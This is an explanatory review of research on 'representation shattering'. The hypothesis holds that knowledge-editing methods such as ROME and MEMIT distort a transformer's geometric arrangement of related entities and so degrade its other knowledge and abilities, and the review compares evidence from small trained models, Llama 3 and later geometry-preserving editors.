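# Representation Shattering: How Knowledge Edits Distort a Transformer's Representations of Entities

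## What is representation shattering, and what was it meant to explain?

Representation shattering is a hypothesis about why knowledge editing damages language models. Knowledge editing changes a fact stored in a trained model by making a targeted change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), without retraining. The edit usually succeeds on the intended fact, but it often damages the model's other answers and abilities. According to the hypothesis, a model holds related entities, such as the months of the year, in a geometric arrangement, and the edit deforms that arrangement. The deformation grows with the distance between the old answer and the new one.

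*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) sets out the hypothesis and tests it on a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and then on pretrained models such as Llama 3. Three of the six authors, Kento Nishi, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and Hidenori Tanaka, proposed the idea. The paper first appeared as a preprint in October 2024, when several groups had measured the damage but few had tried to explain it.

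### Facts as keys and values

Researchers who study knowledge editing represent a fact as a triple of a subject entity, a relation and an object entity, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). They check whether a model has stored this fact by prompting it with "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and seeing whether it continues with "Seattle".

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of activations, called a representation. Each vector is a point in a space of many dimensions, so we can measure the distances between the representations of different entities. Sometimes the points for a family of entities lie along a manifold, a curved shape such as a ring.

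Each layer adds two vectors to its input representation. One comes from attention, which carries information from earlier tokens. The other comes from the MLP, or feed-forward network, which works on each token position separately. Inside the MLP, a first matrix and a nonlinear function produce a vector $k$, and a second matrix $W$ turns it into the output $v = Wk$. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats $W$ as a memory in which the key $k$ identifies the subject and the value $v$ carries what the model has stored about that subject.

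The model uses the same matrix $W$ for every subject. Training finds a $W$ for which $Wk$ is close to the right $v$ for a great many pairs $(k, v)$, so changing one pair requires changing the matrix that all the others depend on.

### How ROME rewrites one fact

The same paper introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, the editing method in most of the experiments by Nishi and colleagues. To choose which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues ran factual prompts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then ran them again with random noise added to the subject's tokens. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time to its clean value, to see which states could bring back the right answer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's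 name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, which is why ROME edits an MLP in the middle layers.

The editor next computes the key, $k_*$, by putting short random texts in front of the subject's name and averaging the vector $k$ at the name's last token across these texts. Averaging keeps the key from depending on one particular context.

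Gradient descent finds the new value, $v_*$, before any of the model's weights change. It searches for a vector that, when it replaces the MLP's output at that token, makes the model predict the new object, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. A penalty term discourages changes in how the model continues a prompt such as "Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the landmark's predicted location but not its identity.

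The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

Here $C = KK^{T}$ is the uncentered covariance of the keys already in the memory, which are the columns of $K$ ("uncentered" means the average key isn't subtracted first). It records how large the keys' components tend to be in each direction and which components tend to occur together. The true set of stored keys is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. Among all the matrices that map $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$, this $\hat{W}$ has the smallest total squared error on the old pairs. The method gets its name from the added term, which has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector.

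*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which replaces the exact condition with a least-squares fit. This lets it insert thousands of facts at once over several layers. *PMET* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) optimises the outputs of attention and the MLP together but uses only the MLP's part to change the weights. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) projects the weight change onto directions in which the keys of a large sample of stored facts have very small components.

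### What the update does to every other fact

ROME keeps the total error on old facts as small as its exact condition allows, but it does not make that error zero. One line of algebra shows who pays. Nishi and colleagues do not go through this calculation; it follows directly from the formula above. Take the key $k$ of any other subject and compare the memory's output before and after the edit:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\cdot\frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

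The first factor is the shift the edit is meant to produce for the edited subject. The fraction is a single number, the share of that shift that the other subject also receives. It equals 1 when $k = k_*$, as it should.

For example, suppose an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris. Let keys have two dimensions, let $C$ be the identity matrix, and let the edited key be $(1, 0)$. The fraction is then the first coordinate of $k$. A neighbour with the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ receives 80% of the shift that replaces "Seattle" with "Paris", and a subject with the key $(0, 1)$ receives none. Whether the neighbour's answer changes depends on later layers.

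Keys at right angles to the edited key are unaffected only if $C$ is the identity. Suppose the two coordinates of a key tend to rise and fall together, so that $C$ has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. The fraction of the shift that a key receives is then its first coordinate minus 0.8 times its second. The neighbour's share drops to 32%, while $(0, 1)$, which didn't move before, now moves by 80% of the shift in the opposite direction.

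In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) had already derived this coefficient for long series of edits. They showed that it is zero only when two keys are orthogonal after whitening, which rescales the space so that the keys' covariance becomes the identity matrix. They then computed it for all pairs among 128 facts in eleven models. Most values were close to zero, and they clustered more tightly around zero in larger models, but every layer of every model had pairs with a nonzero coefficient.

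Some pairs had very high coefficients. In the first layer of four models, the coefficient between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky exceeded 0.95. Editing that layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language also makes it Bukovsky's. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a close relation between the two facts, since both men were native speakers of Russian. But the names also begin and end alike, and a key this early in the network may reflect spelling as much as meaning. The same explanation may also apply to another of their pairs, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1".

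### The damage on record by 2024

By the time the shattering hypothesis appeared, there was evidence of three different kinds of harm from knowledge editing. One was an edit's effect on related facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for this. If an edit changes Lionel Messi's team, for example, the model should also change the league he plays in and perhaps his country of residence, but not the facts about his mother. The benchmark scored only successful edits, on questions whose underlying facts the model could already recall. Even so, the editing methods' average accuracy was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model.

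In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a second group (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) applied up to 1,000 ROME edits to one model in sequence, each to a different subject. The model slowly lost earlier edits until a single further edit crippled it. This happened after as few as 100 edits in some runs and as many as 1,000 in others.

Editing also harmed models' general abilities. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested four editing methods on three models and eight tasks, including arithmetic reasoning, summarisation and sentiment analysis, and found that performance tended to fall as edits accumulated. In the most extreme case, one edit with KN, a method that alters individual neurons, reduced performance to nearly zero on every task. This does not show that one ROME edit can do the same.

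Some explanations already existed. Gu and colleagues blamed weight changes that were too large and made the model overfit to the new facts. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traced ripple effects to correlations among the model's internal vectors, an idea that Hu and colleagues' interference term expressed as a formula. None of these explanations relied on the shape in which a model arranges a family of entities.

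It is surprisingly hard to define what counts as damage when an edit changes a real fact. Nishi and colleagues give the example of an edit that replaces "Michael Jordan won the 1998 NBA MVP" with "Reggie Miller won the 1998 NBA MVP". There is no agreed answer to whether the edited model should now deny that Jordan and the Chicago Bulls reached the finals that year, put Miller on the Bulls, or change the advertising slogan "Be like Mike" to "Be like Reggie". A changed reply about the Bulls could therefore be a fault or a proper consequence of the edit. To avoid this ambiguity, they trained their small transformer on facts about an artificial world. Its 2,048 entities are arranged in three rings, and fixed rules determine how every fact relates to the others.

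### The hypothesis and the reasoning behind it

The hypothesis assumes that unedited models place related entities on a manifold in their internal representations. This assumption has support outside the artificial setting, since the months and the days of the week form rings in Llama-3.1-405B. The hypothesis claims that editing methods distort the manifold to insert a new fact or alter an old one, and that the distortion increases with the distance, along the manifold, between the old fact and the new one. Changing an answer from "December" to "November" should therefore do less harm than changing it from "December" to "July". The distortion is a matter of degree, despite the word "shattering", and Nishi and colleagues measure it with a score, R, which is the relative change in all the pairwise distances between the entities' representations after an edit.

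They also offer an account of why this should happen, in four steps:

1. Transformers store facts as pairs of keys and values in their MLP layers.
2. A model has more facts than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so unrelated facts share overlapping subspaces (researchers call this superposition).
3. Entities and relations often form structured manifolds, such as cycles and hierarchies, and these help the model to combine facts that it never met together in training.
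4. An editing method makes a local change to the weights, which deforms the manifolds and harms unedited facts that lie in the shared regions.

The first two steps come from earlier work and already predict interference. Together they amount to the calculation above, in which any fact whose key overlaps with the edited one receives part of the shift. They don't explain why the loss should extend from single facts to reasoning, but the third step does. Suppose a model finds the month three months after April by moving a fixed distance along its ring of months. The same rule then works for all twelve months, but only while the ring keeps its shape. An edit that moves part of the ring out of place can therefore break the rule for months that no one edited.

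The same calculation partly supports the claim about distance. Every disturbed fact moves by a fraction of the intended shift, $v_* - Wk_*$, so a larger shift disturbs those facts more. If the values for neighbouring answers lie close together and those for distant answers lie far apart, a distant answer needs a larger shift. ROME's formula doesn't guarantee that layout, however, so experiments are needed to test whether distortion grows with distance. A ring suits such experiments well because the experimenter can set the distance by choosing the number of steps between the old answer and the new one.

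## Do edits distort representations in pretrained language models?

Pretrained language models represent some families of entities as rings. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found these rings using sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct each representation from a few directions in a very large set. They grouped similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group's reconstructions arranged the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and another's did the same for the months.

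Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the 144 month prompts correctly and Mistral 7B answered 125. They located the circle in the representation of the starting month, moved the point to another month's position on the circle, and replaced the rest of the representation with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the other month's full representation, so the circle carries the information about which month the count starts from. But GPT-2 also has a circle of months and answered only 10 of the 144 prompts correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to count with it.

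### Do models count along the ring?

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers, rather than by rotating one step per month around a circle. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 in layer 18, and later layers convert 14 to February. Lubana, who helped propose the shattering hypothesis, is one of the paper's senior authors.

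Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt into another. When they copied the state for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from month questions into addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or oddly that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. The answer months do form a ring at the last token, but their probes could not find it reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the addition is finished.

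This removes one argument for the shattering hypothesis, at least for this model. If the model doesn't count by moving along the ring, bending the ring need not disrupt the counting. The ring may still matter before the addition, where it identifies the starting month, and afterward, where the model turns a number into the name of a month.

There is evidence that the shape of these representations plays a role in the model's output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers replaced the representation at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B with points along a curve fitted through the months. The model's answers then moved through the months in calendar order. When the researchers instead used points along a straight line between two months, probability jumped between months that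 are not neighbours.

The ring may not be a continuous curve, though. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the representation around the weekday ring at constant speed in layer 2 of the same model. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Neither the time of day nor uncertainty between two days placed representations in the gaps, so Gupta et al. describe the ring as seven separate states arranged in a circle. The shattering hypothesis is compatible with this, because its distortion score R depends only on the distances between entities, not on what lies between them.

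### Editing the calendar

To test the hypothesis on a pretrained model, Nishi and colleagues edited the order of the months in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their prompts had the form "January is followed eight months later by the month of", with all twelve months and offsets of eight, nine and ten. The correct answer to this example is September, which the edits changed to August, July or June (an edit distance d of 1, 2 or 3).

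For each value of d, they made 36 edits with MEMIT, in batches of four and always in the same order. They chose MEMIT because, in earlier evaluations of large models, damage had shown up most consistently after many batched edits. They then read the representations of the months at the output of layer 19 and tested the model on MMLU-Redux, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, prompting it to reason step by step.

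As d rose from 1 to 3, accuracy on the benchmark fell gradually and the ring became more distorted, both as predicted.

Within a run, every edit shifts the answer by the same number of months, d. Nishi and colleagues don't discuss this, but it helps show where the distortion comes from. If the months lay on a perfectly regular ring, all twelve answers could move d places around it without changing any distance between them, and R would be zero for any d. So the new facts don't themselves require much distortion, and most of it comes from the way MEMIT inserts them.

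But the test is small. It covers three edit distances, one model and a ring of twelve entities, which gives only 66 pairwise distances between entities to compare. Every run contains 36 edits, so the test can't show what a single edit does to a model of this size.

The choice of layer matters too. Nishi and colleagues picked layer 19 because it was the earliest where they could see a clear ring at the last token. If Llama 3 8B adds months the same way as Llama-3.1-8B, it has finished the addition by that layer, and the ring they measured represents the answers but isn't used to calculate them. R also uses straight-line distances, which may be a poor guide to behaviour here. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, at layer 28, straight-line distances between months correlated at only 0.53 with the distances between the model's outputs, compared with 0.89 for distances along the curve.

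Nishi and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mamba 2.8B, a state space model, which processes text by updating a running internal state, rather than a transformer. They used the same prompts, a version of MEMIT adapted to this architecture, and representations from layer 38. The ring again became more distorted as d grew, so the effect is not limited to transformers. They could not run the ability benchmark this time because Mamba 2.8B is not trained to follow instructions.

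### Cities and countries

Not all knowledge is cyclic, so Nishi and colleagues also tested facts that form a tree. They took the five most populous cities in each of France, Spain, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom, and used ROME to change a city's country in GPT-2 XL. No tree was visible when they projected the representations onto a plane. They had no known shape on which to count steps, so they measured edit distance in the model's representations instead. Spain is closer to France there than the United Kingdom is, so moving Paris to Spain was a smaller edit than moving it to the United Kingdom.

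Both edits made the representations of all the cities and countries collapse inward, and the move to the United Kingdom distorted them more. Nishi and colleagues then moved each of the 25 cities twice, once to the nearest country and once to the farthest. On average, R was 1.15 times as large for the farthest country as for the nearest.

That is a weak effect of distance. In the small model trained on rings, going from an edit distance of one to two multiplied R by about twelve. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the ratio for cities isn't adjusted for how much farther the farthest country was. Still, a ratio of 1.15 means that an edit to the nearest country causes roughly seven eighths as much distortion as an edit to the farthest. Some of the remaining difference may follow from the definitions alone, because moving Paris farther across the map changes its distances to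 the other cities by more. The inward collapse of unedited cities is better evidence for shattering, but it happened at both distances.

### Distortion in weak directions

All these tests follow a family of entities that the experimenters chose in advance. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, looked instead at every direction in which a layer's representations vary. They collected the representations of $n$ inputs, subtracted the mean, and used a singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions $u_k$, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$. The typical spread of the representations along $u_k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts a representation by $c_k$ in that direction, its relative change is

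$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

An $R_k$ above 1 means the edit moved the representation by more than the typical spread. For example, a shift of 0.01 gives an $R_k$ of 0.01 where the spread is 1, but an $R_k$ of 10 where the spread is 0.001. Language models have many directions with little spread. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was about 40 million times the smallest. A single edit often pushed $R_k$ above 1 in many directions.

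$R_k$ and R measure different things, despite their similar symbols. Nishi and colleagues' R depends on distances between entities, so it mostly reflects changes that are large in absolute terms. The shift of 0.01 that gives an $R_k$ of 10 could leave R almost unchanged. Ren and colleagues therefore found a second way in which edits disturb representations, rather than replicating the first. They treat a large $R_k$ as a risk rather than a failure in itself, and they don't assume that the weak directions carry meaning.

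To connect $R_k$ with behaviour, they compared its median with the model's performance over a sequence of edits. The rank correlation with locality, which measures how well the model keeps its answers to unrelated questions, was -0.91 for ROME, -0.73 for MEMIT and 0.03 for AlphaEdit. The reported p-values imply only nine data points per method. Everything also tends to get worse as edits accumulate, so two quantities can correlate strongly without one causing the other. AlphaEdit fits the theory poorly, because it did badly on locality even though $R_k$ did not track its locality.

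Ren and colleagues also compared weight editing with SCR, a retrieval method that stores new facts as text outside the model and supplies the relevant ones with each question. SCR did better than all the methods that edit weights. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained for reasoning, SCR averaged 60.2 over four measures after sequential editing. AlphaEdit was next among the main methods at 24.2, and ROME scored 0.3. The unedited model scored 15.5 on unrelated questions, and its score stayed at 15.5 with SCR but fell to 8.0 with AlphaEdit.

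Retrieval makes answers slower. Its success suggests that much of the damage comes from changing the weights and not from the new facts, but it doesn't show which change inside the model is responsible. Weight editing doesn't always ruin reasoning, though. After 100 edits, ROME's accuracy on mathematical problems was close to zero, while AlphaEdit's stayed near that of the unedited model.

### Which facts suffer?

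In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) varied the structure of the facts their models learned. Like Nishi and colleagues, they trained the models themselves so that they knew exactly what each one had learned. The facts linked 200 entities through 50 relations, with five interchangeable names for each entity and relation. They formed two kinds of graph, one in which every pair of entities was equally likely to be linked, and one in which a few entities had very many links and most had few, as in real-world knowledge. The researchers trained models of 6, 12 and 24 layers with the GPT-2 architecture on each graph and edited them with ROME.

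The damage fell mostly on other facts about the edited subject. Only 17% to 57% of these survived an edit, depending on the model. Facts with the same relation but a different subject survived at least 99% of the time. This fits the view of an MLP as a memory in which the key identifies the subject. In the graph with a few highly connected entities, edits to those entities also did more harm overall. The evenly linked graph showed no such pattern.

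In Nishi and colleagues' ring model, by contrast, ROME edits at a distance of two or more destroyed most of the model's knowledge, including facts about other subjects. The results may differ because Takahashi and colleagues' graphs have no ring for an edit to deform. That would support the hypothesis, but the studies also differ in the number of entities, the training data and the size of the models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

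Takahashi and colleagues also found that facts were more vulnerable when their relation resembled the edited one, when their objects lay in a crowded region, and when their representations were distorted. "Distorted" here refers to an irregularity that could make a fact sensitive to small edits, not to the change that R measures after an edit.

In pretrained models, the overlap between the representations of two facts before an edit can help predict whether editing one will damage the other. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) introduced a score for this, called CLaRE, in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*. It is the cosine similarity between the two facts' representations, each taken at the last token of the fact's subject, in the last of the layers thought to store facts. They tested it on 1,000 pairs, each with one edited and one unedited fact, using five editing methods and three models (GPT2-XL,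 GPT-J and Llama 3 8B).

CLaRE's score had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.85 with the change in the unedited answer's log-probability, while an older method that compares gradients reached 0.31 to 0.60. CLaRE's correlations with the shift in the model's whole output were higher, at 0.80 to 0.92. But a layer-by-layer analysis in the same paper, supposedly on the same pairs, gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3. Baser and colleagues also selected the pairs to cover a wide range of damage under AlphaEdit, which can produce stronger correlations than a random sample would.

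Facts about different subjects often overlap in these models. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts in a collection of 11,427. In one cluster of closely overlapping facts, 88% of the links joined facts about different subjects. This supports the shattering hypothesis's claim that unrelated facts share space inside the model, but it doesn't test the claim about shape, because the cosine similarity between two facts doesn't show whether either belongs to a ring. Baser and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and leave the causal mechanism open.

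## Does the distortion cause the damage, and can an edit avoid it?

The case that distortion causes the damage rests on the small transformer that Nishi and colleagues trained on rings of entities. At each edit distance d from one to four, they made 25 counterfactual edits, which replace a right answer with a false one. Both the distortion score R and the loss of accuracy grew with d. They argue that choosing d comes close to manipulating the geometry itself. They call the result "compelling evidence for a causal link" but "do not claim formal proof".

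This caution is justified because the experiment varies d and does not control the geometry directly. Changing d changes the answer that the edit has to produce, which can change several things at once, including the size of the weight update. The experiment therefore shows that longer edits cause more distortion and more damage, but not whether the distortion causes the damage.

### Four editing methods compared

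Nishi and colleagues repeated the edits with three successors of ROME, which lets us test the link between distortion and damage. The table lists the mean R and the mean loss of direct recall (accuracy on facts seen in training, in percentage points) for the test order, a ring whose facts neither the edit nor the editing method uses.

| Method | R at d = 2 | R at d = 3 | R at d = 4 | Loss at d = 2 | Loss at d = 3 | Loss at d = 4 |
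|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.9 | 26.5 | 28.7 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT | 7.5 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 6.9 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 47.5 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| PMET | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

At each of these distances, the methods that distort more also lose more, as the hypothesis predicts, but the loss is not proportional to the distortion. At d = 4, MEMIT causes little more than a quarter of ROME's distortion but loses 70 points, compared with ROME's 78. R differs by only 1.4 between MEMIT and PMET, but their losses differ by almost 18 points.

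One possible reply is that once the ring is badly broken, accuracy is already near its floor and further distortion can barely lower it. R also rises when the whole arrangement expands without changing shape, so ROME's scores may overstate how much worse its distortion is.

The floor can't explain the changes within each method, though. From d = 2 to d = 4, R barely changes for the three successors, while their losses grow by 9 to 19 points. From d = 3 to d = 4, R falls slightly for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, while their losses grow by more than six points. These are averages without published spreads, so the small drops in R may be noise, but a nearly constant R still doesn't explain the growing losses well.

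All four methods lose less than two points at d = 1, and all four cause more distortion at d = 2. Beyond that, distortion clearly increases with distance only for ROME, although Nishi and colleagues write that it does for all four. Either R doesn't measure the kind of distortion that matters, or something else contributes to the damage.

The later methods do much better on corrective edits, which replace a wrong answer with the right one and are closer to what knowledge editing is for. On the same test order, a corrective edit lowered direct recall by 21.8 points with ROME, 6.5 with MEMIT, 3.8 with AlphaEdit and 2.0 with PMET. So even in this small model, an edit that doesn't contradict the other facts can avoid most of the damage.

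### Could one cause produce both?

A large weight change could deform the ring and, separately, disrupt other computations that use the same matrix. R and the loss would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

ROME's method makes this plausible. The key ROME computes for a subject does not depend on the new answer, so d can affect the update only through the shift $v_* - Wk_*$. In the small model, the search for $v_*$ ran for 5 to 500 steps and stopped once the model gave the new answer. A distant answer may need more steps and therefore a larger shift. Nishi and colleagues don't report how the size of the shift varied with d.

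Part of the causal claim is still nearly certain. Representation Shattering measures the representations after the second attention layer, when only one MLP and the output step remain. Any effect of the edit on the answer has to pass through the vector the model holds at this point, so wrong answers require altered representations. But an edit that moved every entity by the same vector could change every answer while leaving the distances between entities unchanged and R at zero. The open question is whether the damage comes from the altered shape or from some other change in the vectors.

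The idea that the edits caused the distortion and the damage separately is more plausible for Llama 3, where damage was measured with a general exam benchmark. Most exam questions don't involve the ring of months, so bending it can't be why the model gets them wrong. The edits must have harmed something else. They may have bent other manifolds or disrupted computations that involve no manifold.

The experiments do not test edits of equal size that leave the ring intact, a control that would separate these possibilities. Researchers could measure the norm (overall size) of the weight change in a harmful edit, then search for another change with the same norm that preserves the distances between entities. If the model stayed accurate after this second change, size alone would not explain the damage, but if accuracy fell just as far, the damage would not require a deformed ring.

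### Superposition and the narrow model

Hu and colleagues consider superposition "the fundamental reason for the failure of lifelong editing", meaning editing that continues throughout a model's use. Superposition explains how shattering arises, so the two accounts are compatible. An edit partly shifts every fact whose key overlaps with the edited fact's key, and shattering is the effect of those shifts on the arrangement of a whole family.

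Each new edit in a series adds interference to every fact already in the matrix, including earlier edits, so the oldest edits are damaged most. But Hu and colleagues' overlap coefficient depends only on the keys, not on the new answer, so superposition alone doesn't explain why a distant answer does more harm than a near one.

Overlap is unavoidable in the small model because it represents 2,048 entities in 24 dimensions, where at most 24 directions can be at right angles to one another. Its keys probably have more dimensions. The model is built on nanoGPT, where the MLP's hidden layer is normally four times as wide as the representation, which would give 96 dimensions. The corresponding layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336.

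Some of this overlap is useful, since neighbours on a ring need similar representations. But the model also has to keep three unrelated rings apart in the same space. Hu and colleagues found less overlap in larger models, so the damage from one edit probably spreads further in this small model than it would in a larger one. The small model is also a hard test for AlphaEdit, which relies on finding directions that stored facts use little.

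### When ROME's denominator is too small

In 2024, researchers traced some of ROME's worst failures to a flaw in its code. ROME divides its weight change by $k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*$. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied single edits that had ruined a model. In GPT-2 XL, this denominator averaged 0.04 for these edits and 9.60 for normal ones, while the numerators differed far less. The small denominator made the ruinous edits' weight changes enormous.

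The code had mixed the intended key, which is averaged over texts placed in front of the subject, with a key computed from the subject alone. The two are usually similar, but in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J the first token of a prompt has an unusual representation, partly because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. A one-word subject at the start of a prompt therefore produced two very different keys and a tiny denominator.

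To fix this, Yang and colleagues used the averaged key throughout. The edits that ruined GPT-2 XL had raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 69 to 26,085. With the fix, it stayed below 71. But the corrected edits succeeded only 5% of the time, because the test prompts still began with the subject. Adding a random prefix to these prompts raised the success rate to 100%, although only 17% of the edits carried over to rephrased prompts. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently identified the mixed keys and found that using either version throughout prevented sudden collapse over a sequence of edits.

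This flaw explains some sudden collapses, but not the effect of distance. The denominator depends on the subject and the stored keys, so it is the same whether an edit moves the answer by one step or four. The flaw is still a real example of the common cause. An oversized update wrecked the model and a normal-sized one did not, and the size of the update explains the difference without reference to a manifold.

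### Editors designed to preserve geometry

If distortion causes the damage, an editor that prevents distortion should also prevent the damage. Two methods from 2026 offer a partial test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, cite the shattering paper as evidence that disrupting a model's geometry can impair its abilities. Their method inserts long passages of text, one after another. When it computes a weight change $\Delta$, it adds the penalty

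$$\lambda\,\|\Delta\Sigma^{1/2}\|_F^2 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta k\|^2$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $kk^{T}$ over keys from Wikipedia text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The right-hand side is the average squared change in the layer's output on ordinary text.

MEMIT uses the same penalty, and for the first edit in a sequence, ManiEdit's formula is identical to MEMIT's for a single layer. ManiEdit differs in that it steers each update away from the keys of earlier edits and divides the text at tokens whose keys have a large value of $k^{T}\Sigma^{-1}k$. Apart from a constant factor, this value is ROME's denominator when the two keys in the denominator match. ManiEdit therefore selects keys for which a small disturbance produces a given shift, the opposite of the keys that made ROME collapse.

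After 500 ManiEdit edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy went from 93.8% to 94.2% on a sentiment task and from 83.6% to 82.5% on judging grammar, and stayed at 76.5% on recognising paraphrases. On most of the six tasks tested, it stayed within 1–2% of the unedited model's. With RECT, a variant of MEMIT that uses the same penalty at the same strength, accuracy on the first three tasks fell to near zero within 100 edits. The penalty alone is evidently not enough to preserve accuracy. However, RECT changed five layers and ManiEdit only one, which confounds the comparison.

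A different team, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, developed GEDIT. It finds the directions in which a model's keys vary most, up to a chosen share of the total variance, such as 85%. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, scaled by how much the keys vary along each, the penalty is

$$\beta\,\|\Delta U\|_F^2 + \mu\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Delta\bar{D}\Delta^{T})$$

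where $\bar{D}$ accounts for the keys' mean and their remaining variation. GEDIT makes $\beta$ infinite, which forces $\Delta U = 0$, so the update cannot act on the part of any key that lies in the protected directions. It also adjusts $\mu$ for each edit, so that hard edits get a weaker penalty and easy ones a stronger penalty.

After 10,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B, the model edited with GEDIT gave the new fact on 64.7% of rephrased prompts, while the rate for AlphaEdit had fallen to zero. Adding GEDIT's protected directions to AlphaEdit raised its success on the original prompts from zero to 77.8%. But GEDIT still caused some damage on GPT-J, where accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 14.3% to 6.1%, compared with 3.6% for AlphaEdit.

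GEDIT also provides evidence against the simplest version of the common-cause explanation, in which only the size of the change matters. At some stages of editing, it changed the layer's outputs for stored keys more in total than a rival method, HSE, but preserved unrelated facts better. So where a change falls must matter as well as its size. This is in some tension with the work of Ren and colleagues, who linked damage to disturbances in weak directions, although they examined a layer's representations, not its keys.

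The main experiments on ManiEdit and GEDIT don't measure the distances between entities, so they don't test shattering directly. An update $\Delta$ changes the difference between the layer's outputs for two entities by $\Delta(k_i - k_j)$, and a ring keeps its shape there if this change is close to zero for every pair. ManiEdit limits an average over ordinary text. Any one family of entities is rare in that text, so the months could move a long way with little effect on the average. GEDIT preserves differences that lie within its protected directions but only discourages changes to the rest. Both methods may preserve rings as a side effect, but their success could also come simply from disturbing the model less.

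### Can structure help an edit?

A model's internal structure may also help an edit spread to the facts that should change with it. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models with 206 million parameters on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. For half of the families, they left out every fact about who someone's father or mother was. All the models learned the training facts perfectly, but only some could infer the missing ones. No model could infer them when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, was below 1.0. Above that, the outcome also depended on the random seed.

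The models that succeeded had a bilinear structure. For each relation $r$, such as "husband", Kim and colleagues fitted a matrix $M_r$ so that $s^{T}M_r o$ was close to 1 when $o$ was the right object for subject $s$ and close to 0 otherwise. In the middle layers of a successful model, this score identified the right person more than 95% of the time. Transposing the matrix for "husband" gave a working matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one for "father".

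They then made 50 edits, each changing one woman's husband by fine-tuning a single MLP matrix. Nearly all the edits changed the fact itself, whether or not the model had the structure. But only models with the structure also updated the new husband's wife and the children's father, and these models preserved unrelated facts better. Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear score before editing predicted how well edits spread, with an $R^2$ (the usual measure of fit, not the distortion score) of 0.939.

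This seems to conflict with Nishi and colleagues' experiments, in which one edit could badly damage a small model that represented its entities in rings, but differences between the two studies could explain it. Kim and colleagues used fine-tuning instead of ROME, and their models had 896 dimensions for 10,000 people, or about 11 people per dimension. They also gave each new husband the same family name as the old one. They argue that structure is not enough and that the editing method must also preserve it, but they did not measure whether it survived their own edits. They also have not shown that large pretrained models have this structure.

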